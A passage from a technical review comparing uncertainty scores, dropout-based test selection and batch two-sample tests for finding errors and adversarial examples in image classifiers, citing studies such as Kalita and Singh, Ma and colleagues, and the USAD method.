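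CS probably does better than LS because CD measures confidence indirectly. With two classes, raising the margin by 0.5 increases MSP from 0.50 to 0.62 if the classes were tied, but only from 0.993 to 0.996 if the margin was already 5. The same change in the logits therefore gives a confident image a much lower CD, so a high CS partly reflects high confidence.

When Kalita and Singh strengthened the alterations made by all six operators over five levels, the AUROC of CS on the fully trained networks fell from 0.903 to 0.755. Dropout is often a strong alteration too, so it is doubtful that VRO would find natural errors better than LS does, but Kalita and Singh did not test this.

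One score based on altered images did beat MSP. It averages the class probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image and uses the highest average as the confidence. On the fully trained networks, it scored 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. It uses the extra runs to estimate the confidence better instead of counting disagreements. CS takes seven runs per image, which in practice made the classifier 8 to 15 times slower.

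### Noisy images

The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the clean logits. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a public collection of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Across all corruptions, CS was again slightly worse than MSP at finding errors (0.828 against 0.835). But CS beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, though it was about 0.04 worse on blurred images.

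The classifiers were most overconfident on noisy images, where their average MSP exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Across the 19 corruptions, adding LS and CD to confidence helped more when the classifiers were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

The most useful operator on noisy images was blur. A score using only blur had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes part of the noise. If the label then changes, the noise probably produced the original label. Two noisy images can have the same logits, one because of its content and the other because of the noise, and blurring affects them differently.

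This benefit was hard to exploit. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine LS and CD with the confidence scores and measured how much the extra features improved its AUROC on noisy images:

| Training images | Improvement on noise |
|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images | +0.009 |
| Corruptions other than noise | +0.002 |

They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift for which the system has already seen labeled examples. That holds for the trained combination but is too strong for CS itself, which beat the margin on noisy images without any training on them. Choosing CS still requires knowing that the images are noisy, because the margin works better on blurred ones.

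### When attacked images are the more confident ones

Kalita and Singh used ten steps of PGD to attack the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, with a fixed limit, or budget, on the change to each pixel. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images at three budgets. An AUROC above 0.5 means that clean images tend to have the higher score. Embedding drift is how far the operators move the values in the layer before the output, and a small drift counts as a sign of a clean image.

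| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| CS | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| LS | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| CS, noise operator only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

An AUROC of 0.023 means that the classifier is more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one in about 98% of pairs. A rule that treats low confidence as a sign of attack would therefore flag clean images first and pass nearly all the attacked ones.

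PCS must show much the same reversal, because it is always at least 2 × MSP − 1 and so approaches 1 whenever MSP does. Yet in the 2020 study, PCS had an AUROC of at least 0.79, and usually above 0.96. The attacks in that study mostly stopped once the label had changed. PGD uses all its steps, and a larger budget lets it push the wrong class further ahead of the others.

On these images, reversing the rule to flag the most confident ones first gives an AUROC of 0.895 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. The second figure is the highest in the table. But the reversed rule would miss attacks that stop at the boundary.

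CS kept its direction at all three budgets and beat MSP in all 42 runs at each budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment. It got weaker as the budget grew, so images that the attack had pushed further were also more stable. Among the images from the testing tools in the 2020 study, VRO was similarly lower at higher PCS.

Capelli and colleagues provide an independent check. C&W and DeepFool put the wrong label only slightly ahead, and MSP detected these attacks with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96. BIM and PGD gave the wrong label high confidence, and the AUROC of MSP fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Feature squeezing still reached 0.81 to 0.91 on these two attacks. This confirms that confidence can't reliably detect such attacks and that comparing the classifier's outputs on altered images can still work. It doesn't confirm the reversal, because MSP fell to about chance but not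 below it.

### Would VRO survive a confident attack?

CS depends heavily on the choice of operator. With only the noise operator, it falls almost as far as MSP at the larger budgets. Adding weak random noise apparently does little to undo an attack, so a confident wrong label stays confident and stable. Blur and JPEG compression remove fine detail, which may include much of what an attack changes. Dropout removes nothing from the image, so VRO may not respond as CS does with the full set of operators.

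Bahat and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran the C&W attack on ImageNet photographs with its stopping margin K set to 0 and to 8, and tested MSP, dropout and their own measure based on the left-right flip as detectors. Raising K hardly increased the change to the pictures, but it substantially weakened MSP and dropout. The flip measure still had an AUROC close to 1.

The dropout detector in that comparison, which Carlini and Wagner had also tested, uses the variance across runs rather than the share of labels that change, so the result may not apply to VRO. But because VRO ≤ 2(1 − p), VRO must also be low if the attack's label keeps a high average probability under dropout. VRO could still detect a confident attack if the label that has high confidence in the ordinary run no longer ranks first under dropout, as happened with KuK's HH images.

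Kalita and Singh also tried an attack that took their detector into account, on four of the networks. At its strongest setting, the detection AUROC of CS fell to 0.09 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255, but only 6% and 9% of the attacks changed the label, so those two AUROCs mainly describe failed attacks. An intermediate setting is more worrying because, at 8/255, 86% of attacks still succeeded and the detection AUROC fell to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tested only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the detector is robust.

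### Stable errors without an attacker

Wrong labels can be stable without any tampering. On the retinal scans, a frozen ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.629 and an average LS of 0.913. Rotating these small scans by 2 degrees left them unchanged, so only the other five operators could flip a label, and they did so 10.4% of the time. Even if every flip had happened on the 37.1% of scans that were misclassified, those scans would have kept their labels in 72% of cases.

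Poor training is not the main explanation. Kalita and Singh trained another ResNet-18 from scratch on retinal scans alone. Its accuracy rose to 0.753, but LS also rose, to 0.953, so the model still mislabeled about a quarter of the scans, and most of those wrong labels were stable.

Part of the cause is a mismatch between the class proportions in training and testing. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. In the test data, all four classes were equally common. The frozen ResNet-18 correctly classified 12% of the drusen scans. A network trained on few cases of drusen will be biased towards more common classes, and a slight blur or change of brightness does not affect that bias.

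The mismatch can be corrected by adding ln(test share / training share) to each class's logit, where the shares are the class's proportions of the test and training data. This adds ln(0.25/0.080) = 1.14 for drusen and ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64 for normal scans, so the drusen logit rises by 1.78 relative to the normal logit. Across all the convolutional networks tested on these scans, the share of drusen recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The gap between average CS and accuracy shrank by about 40%, from 0.264 to 0.162, and the rest of it remains unexplained.

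Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. The resulting classifier recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet their LS was 0.82, not far below the 0.87 they had with the full training data.

Dropout runs may well share such a bias, because they all come from one network trained on one dataset. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, report stable errors under Monte Carlo dropout itself. Their classifier detects coughs in sound recordings from a picture of each recording's frequencies over time. With 20 dropout runs per recording, predictive entropy averaged 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones. Keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. Solkhan and colleagues attribute this to errors on which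 the runs do not differ.

That result is hard to reconcile with another in the paper. After temperature scaling, keeping the most confident half of the recordings raised accuracy by more than 11 points. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how the recordings rank by confidence, so the dropout average must have ranked them very differently from the ordinary run, although the paper describes the two as close. The entropy figures suggest that dropout can miss errors, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often it does.

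### The dropout rate and the scale of the logits

In one experiment, Kalita and Singh altered the network as well as the image. They trained new output layers for a ResNet-20 CIFAR-10 classifier. Two of these layers used dropout that stayed on during testing, and another was trained for only 50 steps.

| Output layer | Accuracy | Average MSP | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, no dropout | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.943 |
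| Dropout rate 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.819 |
| Dropout rate 0.9 | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.249 |
| 50 training steps, no dropout | 0.793 | 0.255 | 0.909 |

Without dropout, the operators flipped 5.7% of the labels. With dropout, the same operators on the same kind of images flipped 18.1% at a rate of 0.5 and 75.1% at 0.9. The dropout figures are not VRO values, because the run on the original image also used dropout, but they show how much disagreement depends on the dropout rate the experimenter chooses. By the 2020 cut-offs, an average disagreement of 0.181 would be low and 0.751 would be high. Much of the increase accompanies a sharp drop in accuracy, so at a rate of 0.9 the disagreement reflects damage to the network more than it reflects the images.

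By contrast, the briefly trained layer has low confidence but stable labels. Its average MSP is only 0.255, and since PCS can't exceed MSP, its average PCS is below the 0.3 cut-off for low confidence. Yet 90.9% of its labels stayed the same under the operators, and 79.3% were correct. If LS replaced VRO, a typical image on this classifier would be LL, a category that Zhang and colleagues needed a genetic search to fill.

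The scale of the logits probably explains this. After 50 steps the new layer's weights are still small, so its logits are close together and the probabilities are nearly equal. The operators also change the logits by proportionally small amounts. Dividing every logit by ten would not change which images flip, so LS, like VRO, does not depend on the overall scale of the logits. PCS does depend on it, so temperature scaling can move an image from HL to LL without changing any label.

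## Choosing which images to test by confidence and dropout variance

A team that wants to know where a classifier fails usually has far more images than people can label. Suppose it has 100,000 unlabelled photographs and can pay for 10,000 labels. If the classifier gets 8% of the photographs wrong, a random 10,000 will contain about 800 of the 8,000 errors. To find more errors with the same number of labels, test selection ranks the images by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, and people label those at the top of the list. The team can then study the errors or retrain the classifier on the newly labelled images.

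Choosing images to test is less demanding than detecting attacks, because a ranking needs no cut-off and it doesn't matter whether an error comes from an attacker or from a difficult picture. The purpose of test selection is to find errors, including the natural ones that an attack detector would flag by mistake.

### Four ways to rank

Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, ranked images by the following scores:

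- MSP, with the lowest first.
- Softmax variance over 50 dropout runs, with the highest first.
- Weighted variance, which is the softmax variance divided by MSP, with the highest first.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) score, which uses only the labels from the dropout runs, with the lowest first.

If hₖ is the share of runs that return class k and C is the number of classes, then

KL = Σₖ hₖ ln(C · hₖ)

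KL is 0 when the runs are spread evenly over all classes and ln C, or 2.30 for ten classes, when they all return the same class. Unlike VR, it depends on how the minority votes are distributed. If 36 of 50 runs return one of ten classes, VR is 0.28 regardless of what the other 14 return, but KL is 1.71 if those 14 all return one other class and 1.16 if they are split evenly over seven. Like VR, KL does not use the original label, so it cannot identify images on which the dropout runs agree with each other but not with the ordinary run.

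The weighted variance is the dropout variance divided by confidence (MSP), but confidence has limited influence on the ranking. With ten classes, MSP is at least 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies the variance by at most ten. An image with low confidence and almost no variance therefore still ranks near the bottom.

### Did variance beat plain probabilities?

Ma and colleagues used a shortened VGG16 network with 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network with 92.9% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. They skipped the MNIST digits because they considered them too easy. The VGG16 was trained without standard dropout, so they added it afterwards at a rate of 0.2. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation assumes training with dropout and therefore doesn't cover this network.

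The table gives the absolute Kendall correlation between each score and whether the classifier was right. Ma and colleagues tested the real test images alone and also with added adversarial images from DeepFool, FGSM or JSMA. JSMA is an attack that changes the few pixels with the most influence on the label.

| Test images | MSP | Variance | Weighted variance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.321 | 0.302 | 0.374 | 0.416 |
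| CIFAR-10 and DeepFool | 0.659 | 0.551 | 0.625 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-10 and FGSM | 0.664 | 0.605 | 0.686 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 and JSMA | 0.664 | 0.582 | 0.657 | 0.626 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.308 | 0.285 | 0.318 | 0.384 |
| Fashion-MNIST and DeepFool | 0.434 | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.503 |
| Fashion-MNIST and FGSM | 0.670 | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.709 |
| Fashion-MNIST and JSMA | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.665 | 0.672 |

Ma and colleagues summarise these results as correlations of about 0.4 on real data and 0.6 with adversarial data added, and call the former moderate. But a Kendall correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot get anywhere near 1 when errors are rare. If errors make up a share e of the images and no two images have the same score, the usual version of the correlation is

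τ = (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(2e(1 − e))

With an error rate of 7.7%, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.377. The CIFAR-10 correlations of 0.321 and 0.302 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 for MSP and 0.90 for variance. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUROCs are about 0.92 and 0.89. So both scores rank errors well, with MSP slightly better.

These conversions are rough because tied scores raise the correlation. KL exceeds the ceiling of 0.377 on CIFAR-10, which is possible only because many images tie. All images on which the 50 runs agree have the same KL. Its lead in the table is therefore not good evidence that it ranks errors better. By the same formula, the weighted variance would have an AUROC of 0.997 on CIFAR-10, which is hard to believe for a score so similar to the variance. The Pearson correlations on real images are mixed. Variance is slightly ahead of MSP on CIFAR-10 (0.463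 against 0.444) and behind it on Fashion-MNIST (0.425 against 0.488).

With adversarial images added, MSP beats variance in all six rows. Ma and colleagues conclude that such images make the task easier and are a poor test of a selection method. But they describe FGSM as running only until the label changes, which leaves MSP low. An attack that continued past that point would produce images with high MSP, which would be ranked last for testing.

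Variance did predict misclassification much better than MSP in one comparison. Ma and colleagues ran FGSM on 100 images and kept two versions of each, the last one that the classifier still labelled correctly and the first one that it got wrong. Both are close to the decision boundary, so MSP should barely differ between them. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with misclassification was 0.200 for MSP and 0.651 for variance, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.64 and 0.96. On Fashion-MNIST, both correlations were close to zero. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it comes from 200 images and was favourable on only one network, and because Ma and colleagues contradict their own table by writing that no measure did well on either dataset.

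### Retraining gains

Ma and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. They trained each network on 10,000 random images, then repeatedly added the 5,000 that ranked highest and retrained. After three rounds, accuracy on separate test images had risen as follows:

| Selection | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.5 points | +7 points |
| MSP, variance or KL | +2.2 points | +8 points |
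| Best combination | +2.7 points | +9 points |

The improvements of "up to 80%" and "up to 29%" in the paper's summary are relative differences between these gains, since 2.7 is 80% more than 1.5 and 9 is 29% more than 7. The best combinations led to accuracy 1.2 and 2 points higher than random selection did, and only 0.5 and 1 point higher than MSP alone.

The best combination on Fashion-MNIST ranked images by variance or KL and used MSP to break ties. Breaking ties makes sense for KL, which leaves many of them. Exact ties in variance should be rare, so it is unclear why MSP helped there too. The figures are medians of five runs with no reported spread, so a difference of half a point could be partly chance.

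### Errors at the bottom of the list

All these rankings assume that errors come with uncertainty. To see what happens when some do not, suppose there are eight images and enough money to label three.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Classifier is | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |

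Ranking by low MSP selects A, B and C first. The classifier got only one of these wrong, while three images chosen at random would include 1.1 errors on average. Image G, which is wrong and confident, is the seventh to be labeled.

Dropout could help with both problems, but only on certain images. If most dropout runs on A and B return the original label, those images are LL and a ranking by VRO moves them down. If most runs on G return a different label, G is HH and moves up. But if the runs on G repeat the original wrong label, G is HL, and its confidence and VRO look like those of an ordinary correct prediction.

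Hu and colleagues tested how much such images matter by adding the output of their genetic search to the test set. They used two networks on each of five datasets and set the budget at 10% of the test set. They measured success by dividing the number of errors found by the number of labels or the total number of errors, whichever was smaller. The table gives averages over the ten networks. For the last column, they counted only the added errors.

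| Selection | Original images | Unsure but correct images added | Share of added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| MSP | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| VR | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

On the original images, VR matched MSP on one network and did worse on the other nine. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, likewise found that simple scores from the softmax output do as well as DeepGini, which ranks images by 1 minus the sum of their squared class probabilities.

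The unsure images had a PCS of at most 0.01 on the digit and CIFAR-10 datasets, and at most 0.05 on the others. Hu and colleagues added as many of these images as could be labeled, so they could take up nearly the whole selection, and MSP did worse than random selection. VR found almost three times as many errors as MSP, which is the best evidence so far that dropout can correct a ranking by confidence. But the search selected images for low MSP and PCS, without using the dropout runs. A search for correctly classified images with high VR would presumably have hurt VR more.

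The confident errors had an MSP above 0.95, or above 0.5 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The search for them again did not use the dropout runs, yet VR missed practically all of them. On MNIST, VR selected 1,000 images to label, far more than the 113 errors LeNet-5 makes on the original test set, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the misses. About 100 of the selected images were errors, and fewer than five of those came from the 1,000 added errors. The added errors that VR missed must have been more stable under dropout than the roughly 900 correctly classified digits it selected instead. Their wrong predictions were stable, like the natural errors on retinal scans that persisted under mild image changes.

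VR had no clear advantage for retraining either. Hu and colleagues retrained each network on the selected images and measured the change in accuracy. On the original data, the average gain was 3.94 points with VR, 3.91 with MSP and 1.62 with random selection. When the pool included correctly classified but uncertain images, the gains with VR and MSP fell to 0.60 and 0.40 points, and random selection lowered accuracy by 0.97 points.

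As with KuK's images, the tests don't measure how common such images are in practice, and they rely on the altered images still showing what the originals did.

### Distance from the training data

Testers could instead use a score that directly measures how unfamiliar an image is. One such score, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), compares images by their values in a hidden layer, which are the network's internal description of each image. It takes the distance from the input to the nearest training image of the predicted class, then divides it by the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class. A high DSA means that the input is relatively far from the training images of the class the network chose.

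*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection measures on images, text and Android apps, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. In the 22 classification settings, DSA found 105 errors on average, compared with 59 each for DeepGini and entropy. Handwritten characters are the only images in these settings, and for them the result depends on how unusual the test set is. The table gives the number of errors found, averaged over the four budgets, so the maximum is 125.

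| Test images | Random | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average of three networks | 4 | 61 | 61 |
| Half corrupted | 14 | 77 | 115 |
| Half attacked | 61 | 118 | 125 |
| Half from EMNIST, another handwriting collection | 10 | 69 | 120 |
| MNIST with unusual class proportions | 2 | 47 | 55 |

On unaltered digits, the distance measure DSA and uncertainty do equally well. DSA does better when half the images are corrupted or come from another source. This fits the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar images that Smith and Gal drew with their blended digits.

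DSA performed much worse in other studies. Ma and colleagues found almost no correlation between DSA and misclassification. In the study by Hu and colleagues, DSA scored 0.61 on the original images, below both MSP and VR, and found only 9% of the added confident errors, the same as random selection. The studies used different networks, budgets and test sets, so the strong result on shifted digits may not carry over to photographs.

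The selection that finds the most errors isn't necessarily the most useful for repairing the model. Retraining on the images DSA selected lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points on average, while retraining on those DeepGini selected raised it by 3.59.

### Pairing ambiguity with unfamiliarity

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combine both kinds of signal in a method called DuFP. It works in four steps:

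1. Record the values in the network's last hidden layer for every training image, grouped by class.
2. For a new image, estimate how densely each class's training images surround it. The closer the neighbours, the higher the density.
3. Compute an ambiguity score, which is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class, and an atypicality score, which is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.
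4. Take logarithms, rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, and add them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Li and colleagues compare DuFP with 22 other rankings, including PCS and MSP. They score each ranking by APFD, which is higher when errors appear earlier. A random order scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 − e/2, where e is the share of errors. Each cell gives the APFD for PCS, then for DuFP.

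| Dataset | Unaltered | Corrupted | Half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.839 / 0.875 | 0.547 / 0.559 | 0.517 / 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.772 / 0.788 | 0.701 / 0.725 | 0.498 / 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.888 / 0.909 | 0.878 / 0.900 | 0.504 / 0.658 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.870 / 0.874 | 0.863 / 0.866 | 0.845 / 0.851 |

DuFP has a higher APFD than PCS in all twelve comparisons, but the gain on unaltered images is at most 0.036. APFD converts to AUROC by the formula AUROC = (APFD − e/2) / (1 − e), where e is the share of images the classifier gets wrong. On unaltered images, the AUROC for finding errors rises from 0.84 with PCS to 0.86 with DuFP on CIFAR-10, and from 0.87 to 0.91 on Fashion-MNIST.

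The gains are largest on the attacked sets, where PCS is near chance on three of the four datasets. Li and colleagues mixed images from FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool in these sets. A ranking by PCS would put images from attacks that stop at the decision boundary first and images from attacks that continue past it last, which could explain the average near 0.5.

Many of the attacks on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, must have failed, so its result is not the exception it appears to be. An APFD of 0.851 is possible only if the network misclassified at most 30% of the images. Half the images were attacked, so even if every error was on an attacked image, the network still labelled at least 40% of the attacked images correctly.

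Li and colleagues classify PCS as a measure of ambiguity and MSP as a measure of atypicality. Their results don't support this distinction, because the APFDs of PCS and MSP are within 0.003 of each other on every image set. Combining MSP with PCS would therefore add little new information. When they varied the weights in DuFP, ambiguity contributed most of the useful information, and giving atypicality a moderate weight usually improved the ranking.

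Pairing PCS with dropout variance follows the same plan, with variance replacing atypicality. Neither of the 2026 studies tested a dropout measure, so how well this would work is unknown. It may not work well, because Smith and Gal found regions far from the training digits where the dropout runs agreed, and Hu and colleagues' confident errors barely raised VR. Distance in a hidden layer does not depend on disagreement between runs, but measuring it requires access to the training data, and an attack could also defeat it by moving an image close to the wrong class in that layer.

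## Testing a batch of images instead of a single one

PCS, VRO and the other scores discussed so far are computed for one image at a time. When clean and attacked images have overlapping scores, no cut-off separates them well. But whoever runs a classifier may only need to know that something is wrong with, say, the last 50 images, so that they can slow down the sender or have a person look at the images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) develops a test of whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones.

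### False alarms and power

This is a two-sample test. It computes a statistic that tends to grow with the difference between the two sets, and raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean batches that trigger an alarm, and the power is the share of batches with attacked images that do. A test that raised an alarm on a random 5% of batches would have a false-alarm rate and a power of 0.05, so chance-level power at that false-alarm rate is 0.05, whereas chance-level AUROC is 0.5.

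To set the threshold, Zhou and colleagues pool the reference images with the batch, divide the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic. They do this 100 times. If the batch is clean, the real division is just one more random division, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 values. The test raises an alarm if the real value is among the top five. Whatever the statistic measures, this happens to a clean batch with probability 5/101, or just under 5%.

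The guarantee assumes that the images are independent draws. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that when a set contained several attacked versions of the same photograph, which are not independent, the shuffling test declared sets from the same source different more often than its nominal 5%. They replaced shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence.

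Their test, SAMMD, is the main comparison in the 2026 study. It takes the values in one of the classifier's last hidden layers as a description of each image and measures the similarity of two descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistic is

(average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

The statistic is close to zero when images resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own. An earlier version failed to detect attacks in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to its measure of similarity, which did not use the classifier's own features. Zhou and colleagues argue that even the newer version, SAMMD, mostly detects changes in the images' average description, and can miss a batch that differs from clean images only in how spread out it is.

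### What VD and PCD measure

Variance discrepancy (VD) targets this spread. Let V be 1 minus the average similarity between different images in a set, so that V is large when the images are dissimilar. Then

VD = (V of the reference set − V of the batch)²

If clean images have an average similarity of 0.4 and the batch has 0.3, V is 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, and VD is 0.01. A batch with an average similarity of 0.5 would also give 0.01, because squaring the difference removes its sign.

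VD is a variance across images, computed from one ordinary run per image, whereas softmax variance is computed from repeated runs on a single image. VD uses neither dropout nor the output probabilities. A batch could have an unusual spread even if the classifier were fully confident and perfectly stable on every image in it.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is closer to the measures of instability in earlier sections. For each image, Zhou and colleagues make 200 copies with faint random noise (a standard deviation of 1/255) and record the hidden-layer values for every copy. They summarise how these values vary, individually and together, in a covariance matrix. PCD then applies the SAMMD formula to these matrices instead of to the images' descriptions. Like dropout variance, each matrix describes how much the network's response to one image fluctuates, but the randomness comes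 from noise added to the image, and the response is measured before the output layer.

The link to confidence is distance from the decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to lie near the boundary and therefore to respond less steadily to noise. To check this, they measured each image's distance from the boundary in the last hidden layer by dividing the logit gap to each rival class by a constant for that pair of classes. The smallest result is essentially a rescaled logit margin. Of the four attacks they compared at a strength of 1/255, FGSM left images closest to the boundary and gave PCD its highest power, 0.311. Four attacks are too few to establish a relationship, but a constructed two-dimensional classifier showed more clearly that PCD rises near the boundary. Moving the batch towards the boundary raised PCD from 0 to 1.64 and left VD at about 0.003, while widening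 the batch raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at 0.

PCD also detects strong attacks, which can push images far past the boundary, so closeness to the boundary can't be the whole explanation. PCD is not directional, so it would flag a batch that is unusually stable under noise as readily as an unstable one. Kalita and Singh found that strongly attacked images were more stable than clean ones when the only alteration was weak noise. A rule that treats instability as the sign of an attack would miss these images, but PCD could still detect them.

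### Combining them

USAD, the combined test, first measures how VD and PCD fluctuate when both sets are clean, by repeatedly drawing pairs of clean sets. With t for the pair (VD, PCD) and S for the covariance matrix of these fluctuations, the statistic is

T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t

If VD and PCD vary independently, T is VD² divided by the variance of VD, plus PCD² divided by the variance of PCD. For example, if VD is three standard deviations and PCD is one, T is 9 + 1 = 10. If they tend to rise together on clean images, the formula gives less weight to a joint rise, because each partly repeats the information in the other.

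The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Take a reference set of clean images, usually 50 or 100, and a batch of incoming ones, usually 50.
2. Run every image through the classifier once and compute VD.
3. Run 200 noisy copies of every image and compute PCD.
4. Combine the two into T.
5. Shuffle the images between the sets 100 times, recompute T each time, and raise an alarm if the real T is among the top five values.

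### Results by attack and strength

Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and two wider networks on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. The table shows the power for the ResNet-50 at a 5% false-alarm rate, with batches of 50 attacked images. Strength is the most that any pixel may change. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks.

| Attack | Strength | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
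|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 0.107 | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.748 |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 0.310 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| BIM | 1/255 | 0.102 | 0.189 | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| BIM | 2/255 | 0.158 | 0.505 | 0.467 | 0.634 |
| C&W | 1/255 | 0.055 | 0.206 | 0.596 | 0.640 |
| C&W | 2/255 | 0.094 | 0.822 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| FGSM | 1/255 | 0.051 | 0.092 | 0.043 | 0.135 |
| FGSM | 2/255 | 0.075 | 0.210 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
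| PGD | 1/255 | 0.090 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.217 |
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.169 | 0.755 | 0.335 | 0.813 |

USAD flags about three in four batches at the weakest AutoAttack setting, while SAMMD flags one in nine. At the weakest BIM setting, USAD misses four in five batches, even though every image in them is attacked. When the perturbation size is 4/255, which is still small, USAD flags at least 96.6% of batches for each of the five attacks.

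Combining the statistics helps most when both are moderately informative. On AutoAttack at 1/255, USAD scores 0.171 higher than the better of the two statistics alone. On BIM at the same strength, the gain is only 0.002, well within the margin of error. On C&W, nearly all the power comes from VD.

The more useful statistic also depends on the classifier. On the vision transformer, PCD alone has a power of 1.000 against all five attacks at 1/255, so adding VD cannot raise it. On the ResNet-18, VD accounts for most of USAD's power, and USAD's gain over VD at 1/255 is between 0.008 and 0.037. The study's main results show a much larger gain for PGD at 2/255, from 0.687 with VD to 0.925 with USAD. But in three further experiments with the same attack and strength and a reference set of 100, USAD's power was only 0.76 to 0.78, about the same as VD alone. The best argument for using both statistics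 is that one can't know in advance which will work.

The ImageNet results are less certain than they look. Each setting has only 500 attacked images, and the 1,000 test batches reuse each one about 100 times, so the small reported error margins don't measure how much the results would change with other photographs.

Zhou and colleagues also say they test on attacked images that fool the classifier. A weak attack succeeds most easily on images that were already near the boundary, so part of the difference from the reference set could come from which images are in the batch rather than from what the attack did to them. Testing the same images before the attack would show how large this part is.

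### Why a batch can reveal what one image does not

Suppose a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on both clean and attacked images, and its mean is 0 on clean images and 0.5 on attacked ones. The AUROC for single images is then Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64. A cut-off of 1.645 flags 5% of clean images and only 13% of attacked ones.

The difference between the means of 50 attacked images and 50 clean reference images is still 0.5, but its random error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so the shift is now 2.5 times the error. With the same false-alarm rate, the power is Φ(2.5 − 1.645) = 0.80. Averaging cancels most of the random differences between images but keeps the shift that the attacked images share, even though the attack is no more visible in any single image. VD and PCD average over pairs of images, so they benefit in the same way.

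The benefit shrinks quickly if only some of the images are attacked. With 10 attacked images among the 50, the average shift is 0.1, half the random error, and the test's power falls to about 13%. Restoring the power to 80% would require an error one-fifth as large, and therefore 25 times as many images in both sets. Enlarging only the batch helps much less, because the error from the reference set remains.

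In the experiments, USAD faced diluted batches of PGD images at 8/255 with a reference set of 100. The table gives its power.

| Share attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

One attacked image in a batch of 50 is thus invisible to the test, even at this strength.

Dilution can also make the combination worse than one of its parts. With PGD at 4/255 and 80% clean images in a batch of 50, VD had a power of 0.778, PCD was near chance at 0.066, and USAD, which combines them, had 0.350. PCD added almost nothing but random fluctuation, which raised the threshold that the combined statistic had to exceed. Adding a statistic like SAMMD's to the other two also lowered the power against PGD at 1/255, from 0.769 to 0.611.

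### What an alarm leaves open

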